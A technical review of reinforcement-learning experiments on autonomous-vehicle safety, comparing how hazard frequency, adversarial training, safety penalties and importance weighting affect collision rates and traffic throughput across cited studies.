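Yan and colleagues do not report how many forced lane changes occurred, so it is hard to say how well the controllers handled each one. An episode lasts at most 320 steps of 0.125 seconds, or 40 seconds. In that time, a test car travelling at 6.69 metres per second gains about 48 metres on traffic that starts at 5 to 6 metres per second. It passes about three cars in each neighbouring lane if the gaps between them are 10 to 20 metres. The table shows what the full method's 7.1% collision rate on two lanes would mean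 for this and other numbers of nearby cars, if every collision followed a forced lane change.

| Cars within range per episode | Expected forced lane changes in 100 episodes | Implied conditional collision probability (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 30 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 59 | 0.12 |

The same collision rate could thus come from a controller that mishandles most forced lane changes or from one that handles nearly nine in ten. Yan and colleagues' default test has 100 episodes per condition, which gives about 15 events when three cars are in range. A controller that survived all 15 could still have a c as high as 18% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Some of their tests must have had more episodes, because 100 episodes cannot produce a result such as 92.9%. In the multi-lane and ramp tests, they ran ten sets of 100.

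Some collisions were probably unrelated to forced lane changes. The DQN with a simple safety check collided in 62% of adversarial episodes, but even with 12 cars in range, only 46% of episodes would contain a forced lane change. The controller also collided in about a quarter of its training episodes in adversarial traffic and in none in ordinary traffic, so it may have learned to drive worse in general. Recording each forced lane change and what followed it would distinguish these causes.

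### Why training on constant hazard did not give robustness

*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, 2022) trains a controller to turn left across oncoming traffic in which every other driver is aggressive. An engineer might expect such a controller to handle milder traffic easily. The controller chooses among six levels of acceleration and braking, and it loses 0.1 points per time step and 5 points for a collision. Aggressive drivers ignore the turning car. Cooperative drivers slow down when it approaches the intersection, but they do not stop if it halts in the road.

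All oncoming drivers were aggressive during training. Lecerf and colleagues then tested the controllers on 200 different mixes of aggressive and cooperative drivers. They averaged the results over four runs with the same random seed.

| Controller | Successful turns | Average score of successful turns | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the highest reward | 49.6% | −1.200 | 12.0 |
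| Cautious alternative | 95.4% | −1.466 | 14.7 |
| Planner choosing between the two | 100% | −1.238 | 12.4 |

The reward-trained controller was optimal only for the traffic in which it trained. In the changed traffic, it was the fastest when it succeeded, but it crashed in half of the cases. With a 5-point penalty for each crash, its average score over all runs was at best about −3.1, while the cautious controller's could be as high as −1.6.

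*Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, a companion paper by Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, describes two ways to make the turn. The car can speed up and pass before the first oncoming vehicle, or slow down and pass through a gap between vehicles. Both depend on predicting when the other vehicles will arrive.

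An aggressive driver is dangerous but easy to predict. In an invented example, an oncoming car is 40 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 20 metres per second. It will arrive in 2 seconds, so a controller that has only encountered aggressive drivers can safely plan to cross just behind it, at about 2.9 seconds. If a polite driver instead slows to an average of 14 metres per second, the car also arrives at about 2.9 seconds and the two collide. Lecerf and colleagues warn that a car that slows too much can cause a crash, though they do not trace individual crashes.

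This result differs from the van example, where training with too many pedestrians only increased travel time. In that example, the road was empty when no pedestrian stepped out, and driving slowly on an empty road is safe. At the intersection, removing an aggressive driver puts a cooperative one in the same place. The controller had never encountered a cooperative driver in training, because the hazard was present with probability 1. The test therefore made a familiar event rarer and also introduced a new one.

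The cautious controller trained in the same aggressive traffic, so it had not encountered cooperative drivers either. Lecerf and colleagues penalised it for driving at speeds similar to those of the reward-trained controller, which pushed it towards slower turns. They also started half of its training episodes from situations that the reward-trained controller had encountered. Without those varied starts, its success rate was 88.5% instead of 95.4%. Slower driving and more varied experience both seem to have helped.

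The planner achieved its perfect record with more information. It simulates both controllers against possible combinations of driver types, rules out combinations that do not fit the speeds observed so far, and picks the controller with the fewest predicted crashes. Its model contains exactly the two driver types used in the test. Real drivers vary more, and Lecerf and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's predictions of their behaviour are simple. The planner still saved a notable amount of time. On successful turns, it needed only 3% more steps than the reward-trained controller, while the cautious controller needed 22% more.

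The experiment changes the mix of driver types but combines the results from all 200 mixes, so it is not a sweep. With two types of driver, 200 different mixes require at least eight oncoming cars, and most mixes of eight or more cars are close to half aggressive. The results therefore provide little evidence about traffic in which only one driver in 20 is aggressive, or only one in 20 is cooperative.

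### Denser and more aggressive traffic

Yan and colleagues' density test is closer to a fixed-policy design. They trained each controller with 24 surrounding vehicles, then tested it at six densities, from 8 to 44 vehicles, for 100 episodes each. The plain DQN stayed fast, but its safety fell the most as traffic grew denser. Safety fell less for controllers with safety checks, and the full method stayed nearly free of collisions at every density while keeping a competitive speed. A controller with no collisions in 100 episodes could still have a true collision rate as high as 3%.

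Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology report similar tests in HighwayEnv, a simpler highway simulator. *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025) compares an ordinary DQN with a quantile DQN, which estimates 50 quantiles of the possible returns for each action instead of their average. Two cautious versions apply CVaR when choosing actions, comparing them by the average of only the lowest 40% or 10% of those estimates. Toadere trained all four controllers on a three-lane highway, then changed one setting at a time and tested each controller for 1,000 episodes with each of five random seeds.

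| Test traffic | DQN | Quantile DQN | Cautious, lowest 40% | Cautious, lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 20.4% / 30.4 | 15.4% / 31.2 | 8.7% / 31.7 | 5.7% / 31.4 |
| Four lanes | 20.8% / 30.0 | 5.2% / 32.6 | 2.7% / 32.4 | 4.4% / 31.7 |
| Six lanes | 20.8% / 29.3 | 5.6% / 32.3 | 2.6% / 32.1 | 6.6% / 31.1 |
| Aggressive drivers | 24.5% / 29.1 | 25.0% / 28.3 | 20.1% / 28.8 | 13.0% / 29.6 |
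| 1.5 times the density | 81.4% / 17.1 | 86.8% / 15.6 | 83.9% / 16.1 | 84.6% / 15.5 |

Each cell gives the collision rate and the average reward. The most cautious version helped most with aggressive drivers, where it had about half as many collisions as the standard quantile DQN and earned 5% more reward. Careful driving gives up some reward, but it can gain more by avoiding crashes, which cut off later rewards. The most cautious version lost reward mainly on the wider roads, where it earned 3% to 4% less without a clear reduction in collisions.

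Caution hardly helped in dense traffic. If 1.5 times the density had only meant 1.5 times as many hazards with the same c, the standard quantile DQN's collision rate would have risen from 15% to about 22%, but it rose to 87%. For the most cautious version, the same calculation predicts about 8%, but the result was 85%. Most of the increase must therefore have come from situations that were harder to survive, since smaller gaps leave less time to brake and fewer places to go. This means a density test cannot predict the effect of more frequent hazards at the same density.

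Toadere also summarises an earlier experiment by Nugroho, Setiadi and Islam (2024), who trained a DQN among 40 vehicles. Its success rate fell from 90% among 20 vehicles to 61% among 80, and its reward fell from 35.6 to 19.3. They ran only 20 episodes at each setting, so these figures are much less precise than Toadere's.

*Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (Polovina, 2025) tests soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards a controller for varying its actions as well as for driving well. The *entropy coefficient* sets how much weight variety gets. Polovina trained controllers on four lanes with 20 other vehicles, then tested them with 10, 30, 70 and 130. A second set of tests used two lanes and aggressive drivers. The table gives the range of results across the four vehicle counts.

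| Entropy coefficient | Crash rate, four lanes | Reward, four lanes | Crash rate, two lanes and aggressive drivers | Reward, two lanes and aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12–22% | 99–112 | 64–71% | 85–95 |
| 0.05 | 2–4% | 123–136 | 4–16% | 116–120 |
| 0.2 | 0–2% | 128–134 | 10–16% | 117–121 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 139–143 | 0–4% | 135–139 |
| Adjusted automatically | 0–2% | 143–152 | 0–3% | 142–148 |

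Polovina's discussion calls the first controller's crash rate on four lanes near zero, but the table gives 12% to 22%.

Polovina's crash rates barely changed between 10 and 130 vehicles, perhaps because the test car never reached most of the added vehicles. HighwayEnv has separate settings for the number of vehicles and their density, and Polovina changed only the number. By default, the simulator places extra vehicles farther along the road at similar spacing. Toadere changed the density setting, which reduces the spacing, so Polovina's steadier results may not reflect a more robust controller.

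The move to two lanes with aggressive drivers had a much larger effect, at least on the controllers with low entropy coefficients. On four lanes, the controllers with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.9 both crashed in at most 2% of episodes. On two lanes, the 0.2 controller crashed in 10% to 16% of episodes and the 0.9 controller in at most 4%, a difference that testing only in the familiar four-lane traffic would not have revealed. Polovina changed the lanes and the drivers together, so the results cannot show which mattered more.

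Greater safety did not mean lower reward here either, since the controller that crashed most also earned the least. The controller with a coefficient of 0.9 crashed about as often as the automatically adjusted one but earned 2% to 6% less, so the extra randomness reduced reward slightly.

Neither thesis reports average speed or throughput, so the effect on traffic flow remains unknown. Reward is a weak substitute because, as Toadere points out, a controller that collides more sometimes earns a higher standard reward in HighwayEnv. On four lanes, for example, the standard quantile DQN earned slightly more reward than the 40% version but collided almost twice as often.

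### Changing how severe or how hidden a hazard is

Some tests keep the hazard present in every run and change its severity. In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025), a learned controller drives the middle car of three. The cars in front and behind each brake at one of 20 levels, from none to 7.5 metres per second squared, and the test repeats each combination 100 times. The learned controller avoided a collision in 99% of cases, compared with 36.77% for conventional cruise control with emergency braking.

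These 40,000 runs estimate c at each severity. The 99% figure gives equal weight to gentle and violent braking, whereas most real braking is gentle, so it is not a forecast for any road. An engineer who knew how often each combination occurs in traffic could weight the results accordingly to get an expected collision rate.

Visibility is another stand-in for how often hazards occur. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) tests emergency braking at a pedestrian crossing, varying the number of pedestrians and how much of the view is obstructed. The hardest combination was a fully blocked view with many pedestrians. In one such run, the best controller waited about 6.5 seconds while people entered and left the crossing. More pedestrians therefore lengthened the correct wait as well as increasing the danger, so a tester who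 looked only at travel time could mistake necessary waiting for excessive caution.

*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), a later study of the same kind of crossing, uses measures that help separate the two. It records collisions and near misses, as well as stalls, unnecessary braking and time to reach the goal, over 100 episodes for each combination of traffic density and obstruction.

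*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a mathematical model instead of a learned controller. It holds the hazards fixed and varies how often the controller fails to handle them. The chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving exceeded 3% with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous situations, and was well below 1% with a rate of 10⁻⁶. If accidents come only from these failures, making hazards ten times as common would cancel out the tenfold reduction in the failure rate.

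## Experiments that change how often events occur in training

An engineer who expects more hazards on the road can put more of them into training. Most experiments of this kind vary only the training, not the test traffic, so their results are easier to attribute to the training.

### A planner that expects hidden pedestrians

The clearest sweep of event frequency is in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019). Schratter, Bouton and colleagues computed a driving policy from an explicit model of a street with a roadside obstacle, rather than training a controller from experience. The model includes the probability that a pedestrian appears from behind the obstacle. The computation weights each modelled outcome by its probability, so it accounts for a pedestrian however rare one is in the model.

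Schratter and colleagues recomputed the policy for several values of this probability and ran each version through the same simulated tests, adapted from Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme for new cars. The car approaches at 50 km/h, and in most tests it will hit a crossing pedestrian unless it reacts. Three extra tests require no reaction, including one with an obstacle and nobody behind it.

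As the assumed probability rose, mean speed, collisions and emergency stops all fell. The frequency of pedestrians in the tests stayed the same, so the drop in collisions came entirely from more careful driving. In a full retrained sweep, the tests would also have contained more pedestrians, which would have offset some of the gain.

The planner can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. A separate emergency system can brake at up to 10, but it intervenes only when it predicts an otherwise unavoidable collision.

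| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| Planner alone | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
| Planner with emergency braking | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

From 50 km/h, the planner needs 24 metres to stop and the emergency system needs 10, not counting reaction delays. The planner therefore has to slow down more when it works alone. With the emergency system as a backup, it could drive 8% faster without a collision. But when Schratter and colleagues switched off the backup and kept the faster policy, the car hit the pedestrian.

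The zeros in the table arise partly because Schratter and colleagues chose the fastest settings that had no collisions in these same tests. The mean speeds probably understate how fast the car would drive on a street where pedestrians rarely step out, because they include many runs in which it had to brake for someone.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

A learned controller has to experience pedestrians stepping out, and its training algorithm has to detect their effect among everything else that happens, because there is no single number the engineer can raise instead. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this need to learn from rare events is the root of the safety problem in driverless cars.

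Liu and Feng's argument concerns the *gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts the network. The algorithm estimates it by averaging the adjustments computed from many samples of experience. Liu and Feng divide the samples into ordinary ones and a small share ρ of safety-critical ones, and assume that the ordinary adjustments cancel out on average. Replacing the ordinary adjustments with zeros then removes their noise without changing the expected gradient. Liu and Feng prove that keeping them makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large, or at least a million times as large if one sample in a million is critical. The proof requires ordinary and critical samples to produce adjustments of similar size, which Liu and Feng consider plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

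A made-up example shows how this affects the amount of data needed. Suppose a pedestrian appears with probability p each time the car passes a parked van. Each passage with a pedestrian produces an adjustment of +1 (more caution), and each uneventful passage produces +1 or −1 (less caution) with equal chance. The true average adjustment is then p. The noise in an average over n passages is about 1/√n, which shrinks to the size of the true average when n = 1/p². If the adjustments from uneventful passages are set to zero, the noise falls to about √(p/n), and n = 1/p is enough.

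| Event probability | Passages needed, all adjustments counted | Passages needed, uneventful ones set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

When all adjustments count, an event that is ten times as rare requires 100 times as much data. The million passages in the middle row contain about 1,000 pedestrians, which is enough examples, but noise from the other 999,000 passages hides what those examples have in common.

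Dense learning, which trains only on the critical moments, would remove this noise. Liu and Feng point out that the algorithm needs near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions prevent a crash. They would leave out the uneventful part of a drive that ends in a crash.

The assumption that ordinary samples cancel out is doubtful for driving. The controller learns from uneventful passages that caution slows the trip, and in the earlier van example, driving fast saves 6 seconds in each one. If the engineer discards them all, the remaining data mostly favour slowing down. This happened with Luo and colleagues' model, which learned to brake indiscriminately when they trained it without pedestrian-free scenes.

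*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of rarity in a task unrelated to driving. A simulated agent meets possible partners one at a time and decides how much effort to offer and whom to accept. Each partner has probability p of being willing to cooperate, and unwilling partners never cooperate, whatever the agent does. The episode ends with the first agreement, so the agent should wait for a generous partner, which earns it up to 50 points.

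One study compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that scores 14 versions of the policy on a whole episode each and moves towards the best. When every partner was willing, both methods typically scored between 45 and 48. At p = 0.1, CMA-ES still scored 46.2, while PPO scored 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one. PPO's agents became less selective, though they did not fail completely, and many of those with the small network accepted any partner.

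PPO updated the policy every 4,000 steps, and at p = 0.1 about 3,600 of those steps involved a partner who would never cooperate. CMA-ES uses only each episode's total score, which those steps do not change.

Evolutionary search may still not solve the problem for driving. Ecoffet and colleagues made the episodes longer as p fell, so each one could still include about 100 willing partners. If each version of a driving policy passed 100 vans at p = 0.0001, 99% of the versions would meet no pedestrian, and the fastest would usually score best. To meet 100 pedestrians, each version would have to pass about a million vans.

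### Harder and more varied traffic

*RCG* (2025), a study of how to generate dangerous scenarios, describes truly critical interactions in driving datasets as sparse or missing. One remedy is to replace recorded traffic with more demanding synthetic traffic.

*Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (2024) compares two ways of training a controller to follow another car. Controllers trained on recorded driving could collide in critical situations. A controller trained on diverse and challenging situations generated by a random process had no accidents in tests, even when the car in front braked as hard as it could. The tests used both real and artificial driving by the car in front, all of it different in kind from the training data.

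The controller was also *string-stable*, meaning that when the first car in a line changes speed, the disturbance does not grow as it passes back through the cars behind it. This directly benefits traffic flow, because growing disturbances produce stop-and-go waves. In this task, at least, training for emergencies did not lead to driving that disrupts traffic.

*Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies* (Hart, 2025) found the same pattern in obstacle avoidance. Controllers trained in natural or naturally inspired environments performed poorly in extreme situations, and training in synthetic environments with more critical situations made them more robust. Hart also recommends including measures such as time to collision in the objective and the controller's observations. Neither study isolates the effect of event frequency, because synthetic traffic can be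 more varied as well as more dangerous.

*Domain randomisation* increases variety directly by changing the simulator's settings from one episode to the next. Zwetsloot (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of DQN and QR-DQN under domain randomization*, tried it in HighwayEnv with the two algorithms Toadere used, an ordinary DQN and a quantile DQN. Zwetsloot trained each version five times, then tested it with 5 to 10 vehicles per lane. The table gives crashes per ten episodes, followed by the average reward per step.

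| Vehicles per lane in training | DQN | Quantile DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the default) | 4.8 / 0.776 | 3.8 / 0.754 |
| 6 to 9 | 3.4 / 0.758 | 3.4 / 0.766 |
| 8 or 9 | 3.0 / 0.752 | 1.6 / 0.746 |

Training only with many vehicles gave the fewest crashes and reduced the reward per step by 1% to 3%. However, the drop in crashes from the first row to the last is 1.0 standard errors for the DQN and 1.7 for the quantile DQN, so both drops could be due to chance.

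Zwetsloot also varied four settings at once during training: the number of vehicles, their density, the number of lanes and how readily other drivers make way. In tests with a still wider range of settings, crashes changed negligibly, from 3.4 to 3.8 for the DQN and from 2.4 to 2.2 for the quantile DQN. Variety alone did not help, and Zwetsloot concludes that training should concentrate on difficult conditions.

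Lecerf and colleagues' controller trained only among aggressive drivers and then crashed in half of the tests in milder traffic. This seems to conflict with Zwetsloot's result, but the milder traffic included a kind of driver that the controller had not encountered in training. Zwetsloot's test had fewer vehicles but no new kind of driver, so the controller could reuse what it had learned.

### Replaying known failures

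An engineer can search for situations that a controller handles badly and repeat them in training, instead of making all traffic harder. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) did this in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, using PPO to train a car to follow another on a straight road.

The researchers trained the controller for 300,000 steps and then searched for starting speeds and distances that led to a short time to collision. They saved all 8,192 scenarios from each search in a library. In the next round of training, half of the episodes started from the library, with recent additions more likely to appear, and the other half started from random conditions. They repeated the cycle until the controller had completed three rounds of library training.

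Dagdanov and colleagues compared five search methods. Two of them, grid search and random sampling, cover the possible scenarios without targeting dangerous ones. The other three use earlier results to concentrate on dangerous scenarios. For example, adaptive multilevel splitting repeatedly discards the safest scenarios and searches further among the rest. The researchers then tested all five controllers on the same 1,000 risky scenarios.

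| Search method used to build the library | Collisions in 1,000 risky scenarios |
|---|---|
| Grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 |
| Cross-entropy search | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

Half of each controller's later episodes came from a library, but the worst of the five controllers collided 12 times as often as the best. Each library contained every scenario its search had tried, dangerous or not, so the libraries from grid search and random sampling were mostly ordinary driving. In effect, the five controllers trained at different hazard frequencies. The random-sampling controller is close to a control group because it had the same amount of extra training with little extra danger.

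The comparison somewhat favours the three targeted methods, because Dagdanov and colleagues used them to collect the test scenarios. A simple rule-based driver completed all 1,000 scenarios without a collision, so even the best learned controller had 27 avoidable crashes. The rule-based driver had a shorter average time to collision than the learned controllers, which shows that larger average margins do not guarantee fewer crashes.

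### Training against an adversary

A library needs new searches to stay current, whereas an adversary keeps learning alongside the driver and can look for new weaknesses as the driver fixes old ones. However, the adversary can also become too strong for the driver to learn anything.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) encountered this problem on an empty three-lane road in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The driver had to keep to a lane or change lanes while an adversary disturbed the driver's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. Leaving the road counted as a collision. The baseline driver was trained without disturbances, using the policy-gradient method TRPO.

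The experiments trained the driver and the adversary in two ways. In one, they took turns adapting to each other's latest behaviour. In the other, called neural fictitious self-play, each adapted to the average of the other's past behaviour. The experiments also used two rewards for the adversary. Under the first, it gained exactly what the driver lost. Under the second, it also received a reward for keeping its disturbances below the maximum.

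Only combining averaged opponents with the additional reward reliably improved safety. The driver trained this way stayed on the road in all runs against both a newly trained adversary and heavy-tailed random disturbances. In tests with different vehicle dynamics, it was safer than the baseline but earned slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarially trained drivers were less safe and less efficient than the baseline.

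Ma and colleagues give three reasons. Some drivers became too cautious, and some never recovered from their early failures. Others adapted to an adversary that always pushed as hard as possible and then did poorly against other disturbances. The additional reward made the adversary start gently and use more force only as the driver improved.

Pan and colleagues' experiment in a racing simulator separates how often disturbances occur from what kind they are. After every ten steps by the driver, one step was chosen either at random or by an adversary trying to cause a crash. The driver was an ensemble of ten DQN estimates that shared most of one network. Risk-averse versions also avoided actions on which the estimates disagreed. The table gives each driver's best average crash score per episode, where zero is perfect and each step spent damaged or stuck subtracts 2.5 points.

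| Driver and training | Undisturbed test | Random disturbances | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, undisturbed | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, undisturbed | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, random disturbances | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, adversary | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

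The random and adversarial disturbances were equally frequent in training, but the adversarial ones better prepared the risk-averse driver to face the adversary. It scored −2.0 against the adversary after training with random disturbances and −0.1 after training with adversarial ones. Pan and colleagues explain that a crash usually takes several deliberate steps in the same direction, which random actions rarely produce.

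An adversary that interferes every eleventh step creates hazards far more often than they occur on a real road. Wei and colleagues try to make training more realistic by limiting how many attacks their adversary can make, so that it has to save them for the moments that matter most. Invented attacks can also be implausible, so *RCG* scores them by their similarity to real crashes.

### Correcting for the extra events

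All of these methods show the controller a more dangerous world than the real one, which biases its estimates. Suppose a car approaching a van can expect a return of 60 if it holds its speed and nobody steps out, and −1,000 if a pedestrian does. Slowing down is worth 50 either way. If the event probability on the road is p = 0.001, holding speed is worth

0.999 × 60 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 58.9

and is the better choice. If pedestrians step out with probability p′ = 0.1 in training, the controller learns a value of

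0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −46

and slows down at every van.

Weights can remove this bias. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, use them in a Q-learning algorithm for computer networks in which servers occasionally fail. Each update becomes

Q ← Q + α (w y − Q)

where y is the usual target, α is the learning rate and w is the weight. The weight is p/p′ if the event occurred and (1 − p)/(1 − p′) if it did not. This is the same principle as importance sampling for measurement, but applied to learning.

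In the van example, the weights are 0.01 and 1.11. Suppose the current estimate for holding speed is 50 and the learning rate is 0.1. If a pedestrian steps out, the weighted target is 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10, and the estimate falls to

50 + 0.1 × (−10 − 50) = 44

Without the weight, the estimate would fall to −55. If nobody steps out, the weighted target is 1.11 × 60 = 66.6, and the estimate rises to 51.7. Over many updates, the average target is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 66.6 = 58.9, which is the correct value for the real road.

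The weighted updates are also less noisy. Once the estimate is correct, the error in a single update has a standard deviation of about 33 when training uses the real event probability, and about 23 with oversampling and this correction. Multiplying the whole error by the weight, as w(y − Q), would be better in this example because it reduces the standard deviation to about 3.5 without changing the average.

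Siew and colleagues choose p′ during training so that events' share of the samples matches their share of the estimated long-run cost. They prove that the method converges to the best policy for the true event probability. In simulations with a failure probability of 0.01, it had a lower average cost than Q-learning without oversampling because it learned to keep backups on other servers, although the backups raised the cost of steps without a failure. Some comparison methods learned little more than random behaviour, so the results do not show how large the advantage would be over a well-trained alternative.

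The correction requires that the controller's actions do not affect the probability of the event. This assumption is reasonable for server failures but less so for traffic, where other road users react to the car.

The weights can also add noise when a method applies them to whole episodes. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 per step on the road and 0.01 in training. A 300-step episode without an event then has a weight of about 15, because its weight is the product of 300 small corrections. Only 5% of training episodes have no event, but they must represent the 74% of real episodes that have none. Liu and Feng warn that such variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Siew and colleagues' basic algorithm avoids the problem by weighting one step at a time.

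### Robustness or too much caution

An engineer may prefer to leave out the weights. The extra pedestrians then act like a higher safety penalty. If the original penalty was too low, or the road may become more dangerous, the extra caution could be useful. Otherwise, the car loses time at every van, which is the mismatch loss discussed earlier.

Liu and Feng describe the same trade-off for predictions about other road users. A car that overestimates the chance of dangerous behaviour drives too cautiously, and one that underestimates it can fail unexpectedly. They add that when the true probability is around one in a million, even a small absolute error can be fatal.

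The experiments suggest that training with more frequent hazards need not slow a car down much if the training still includes ordinary driving. Dagdanov and colleagues kept half of their episodes random, and Ma and colleagues' best driver lost little reward. The car-following controller stayed comfortable and string-stable. The clearest warnings come from Luo and colleagues' model and from the drivers in Ma and colleagues' study that faced an overly strong adversary.

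However, none of these studies measured throughput. A direct test would compare the car's speed before and after the extra training as it passes obstacles with nobody behind them. Schratter and colleagues included such a test in 2019, and both of their planners slowed down, while the emergency system on its own did not.

### More driving instead of more hazards

If simulation is fast enough, an engineer can leave the event probability unchanged and collect far more experience. In the earlier gradient example, an event with a probability of one in a million would require 10¹² samples, which would take about 26 hours at OpenGigaflow's speed of 10.5 million vehicle-steps a second. A real network needs many gradient estimates, but at this speed brute force may now be feasible for some rare events.

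*Self-play*, which means training a controller among copies of itself, as OpenGigaflow does, also changes which events occur. The other cars make their own mistakes, so forced cut-ins and blocked lanes can arise without being scripted. But the engineer does not set their frequency directly, and it can change as the cars learn. If all the copies become careful drivers, dangerous cut-ins may become rarer late in training, when the controller is good enough to learn from them. Self-play also cannot produce hazards that the simulator does not contain.

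*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to end-to-end driving, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Processing sensor data takes much more computation per step than reading exact positions from a simulator. With the same amount of computation, a controller that drives from camera images would therefore encounter fewer rare events in training, which makes oversampling them more useful.

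## Experiments on safety penalties and throughput

Training with extra hazards has much the same effect as raising the safety penalty, but changing the penalty is easier because it doesn't require changing the simulated traffic. Experiments that vary the penalty usually report one car's crash rate and speed, and few measure the effects on other road users.

### One car's speed and the road's throughput

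Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, reward throughput directly. They simulate intersections without traffic lights, where a learned controller drives some of the cars and a standard model of human driving moves the rest. All the learned cars share one reward at each step:

reward = vehicles leaving the network − 5 × collisions

The penalty for one collision equals the reward for five departures. Collisions also reduce outflow, which lowers the first term, so the reward would discourage them even without the penalty. No part of the reward depends on any single car's speed.

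On a network with two intersections, controlling a third of the cars gave nearly the same outflow as the best traffic-light timings the researchers could find. The controlled cars behaved much like traffic lights, holding back traffic on one road while a group of cars crossed from the other. The car at the front of the queue has a slower trip, but total throughput rises.

On an open road, throughput can fall while every car keeps its speed. A full lane carries a number of cars per hour equal to their speed divided by the distance from the front of one car to the front of the next. For cars 5 metres long, this gives:

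| Speed | Time gap to the car ahead | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 2,057 |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 s | 1,309 |
| 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 1,800 |

If every driver adds one second of following distance, throughput falls by 36% and mean speed does not change. Halving the speed lowers throughput by only 12%. Reporting only mean speed would therefore hide the larger loss.

Trip time has a different weakness. When cars arrive faster than an intersection can handle them, the average depends on how long the test lasts. If 1,000 cars an hour arrive at an intersection that can handle 900, the queue keeps growing. A car that arrives after one hour waits about 7 minutes, and one that arrives after two hours waits about 13. Outflow stays at 900 an hour however long the test lasts. Yan and Wu chose outflow for this reason. Their simulator also discards cars that cannot enter a congested road, so an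 average over completed trips would leave out the drivers who fared worst.

When the road has spare capacity, outflow is nearly the same whether cars take one minute or three, because every car that enters also leaves. Trip time is the better measure in that case.

### Tracing a curve of safety against efficiency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) trained a controller to turn a car left at an intersection without traffic lights, past another car and a pedestrian. The controller earned 1 point for completing the turn. The researchers varied the collision penalty from 1 to 5 points and the penalty for each time step from 0 to 0.05. Each pair of penalties produced a controller with its own collision rate and crossing time, so together the results show the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

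The experiments also included trained controllers that could choose only from a list of permitted actions, described below. Each controller drove 10,000 simulations. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps.

| Controller | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone | 0.63% / 22.7 | 0.20% / 14.8 | 0.96% / 22.2 |
| Trained on reward, permitted actions only | 0% / 17.2 | 0% / 22.4 | 0% / 28.5 |
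| Random choice of permitted actions | 0% / 77.1 | 0% / 76.3 | 0% / 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05% / 41.8 | 2.18% / 26.6 | 3.62% / 42.1 |

Restricting the controller's actions prevented all 96 collisions when both a car and a pedestrian were present, but made the turn 28% slower. When only a pedestrian was present, the restricted controller was safer and 24% faster, so the controller trained on reward alone had not reached the best available trade-off. A curve produced by varying the reward weights shows only the trade-offs that the training method found, and better combinations of speed and safety may exist.

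The curve also covers only one event frequency, which is very high. Whenever the other car or the pedestrian was absent, it had a 70% chance of appearing at the next time step. On a quieter road, the same weights would favour a faster controller, because the best choice depends on the event probability multiplied by the penalty.

### Why a large penalty can stop the car

When Bouton and colleagues set the collision penalty to 5, the car stayed at its starting position, probably because training failed. Ignoring discounting and any per-step penalty, an attempt to cross that succeeds with probability s has an expected reward of s − 5(1 − s), and standing still has a reward of zero. Crossing is better than standing still only if s is above 83%. A controller trained on reward alone eventually crossed safely about 99% of the time, which would have given an expected reward of 0.94 even at this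 penalty. But a controller early in training crashes far more often, so it gets more reward by standing still and never practices crossing.

Rare events make this problem worse. In the van example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 seconds and a pedestrian steps out on one passage in 1,000. Passing fast is still slightly better on average, at 14.0 seconds against 16.2 for passing slowly. But with a learning rate of 0.1, a single crash worsens the estimate for fast passing by about 1,000 seconds. The estimate needs about 50 uneventful fast passages to recover, and the controller will make few of them because its estimates now favor passing slowly.

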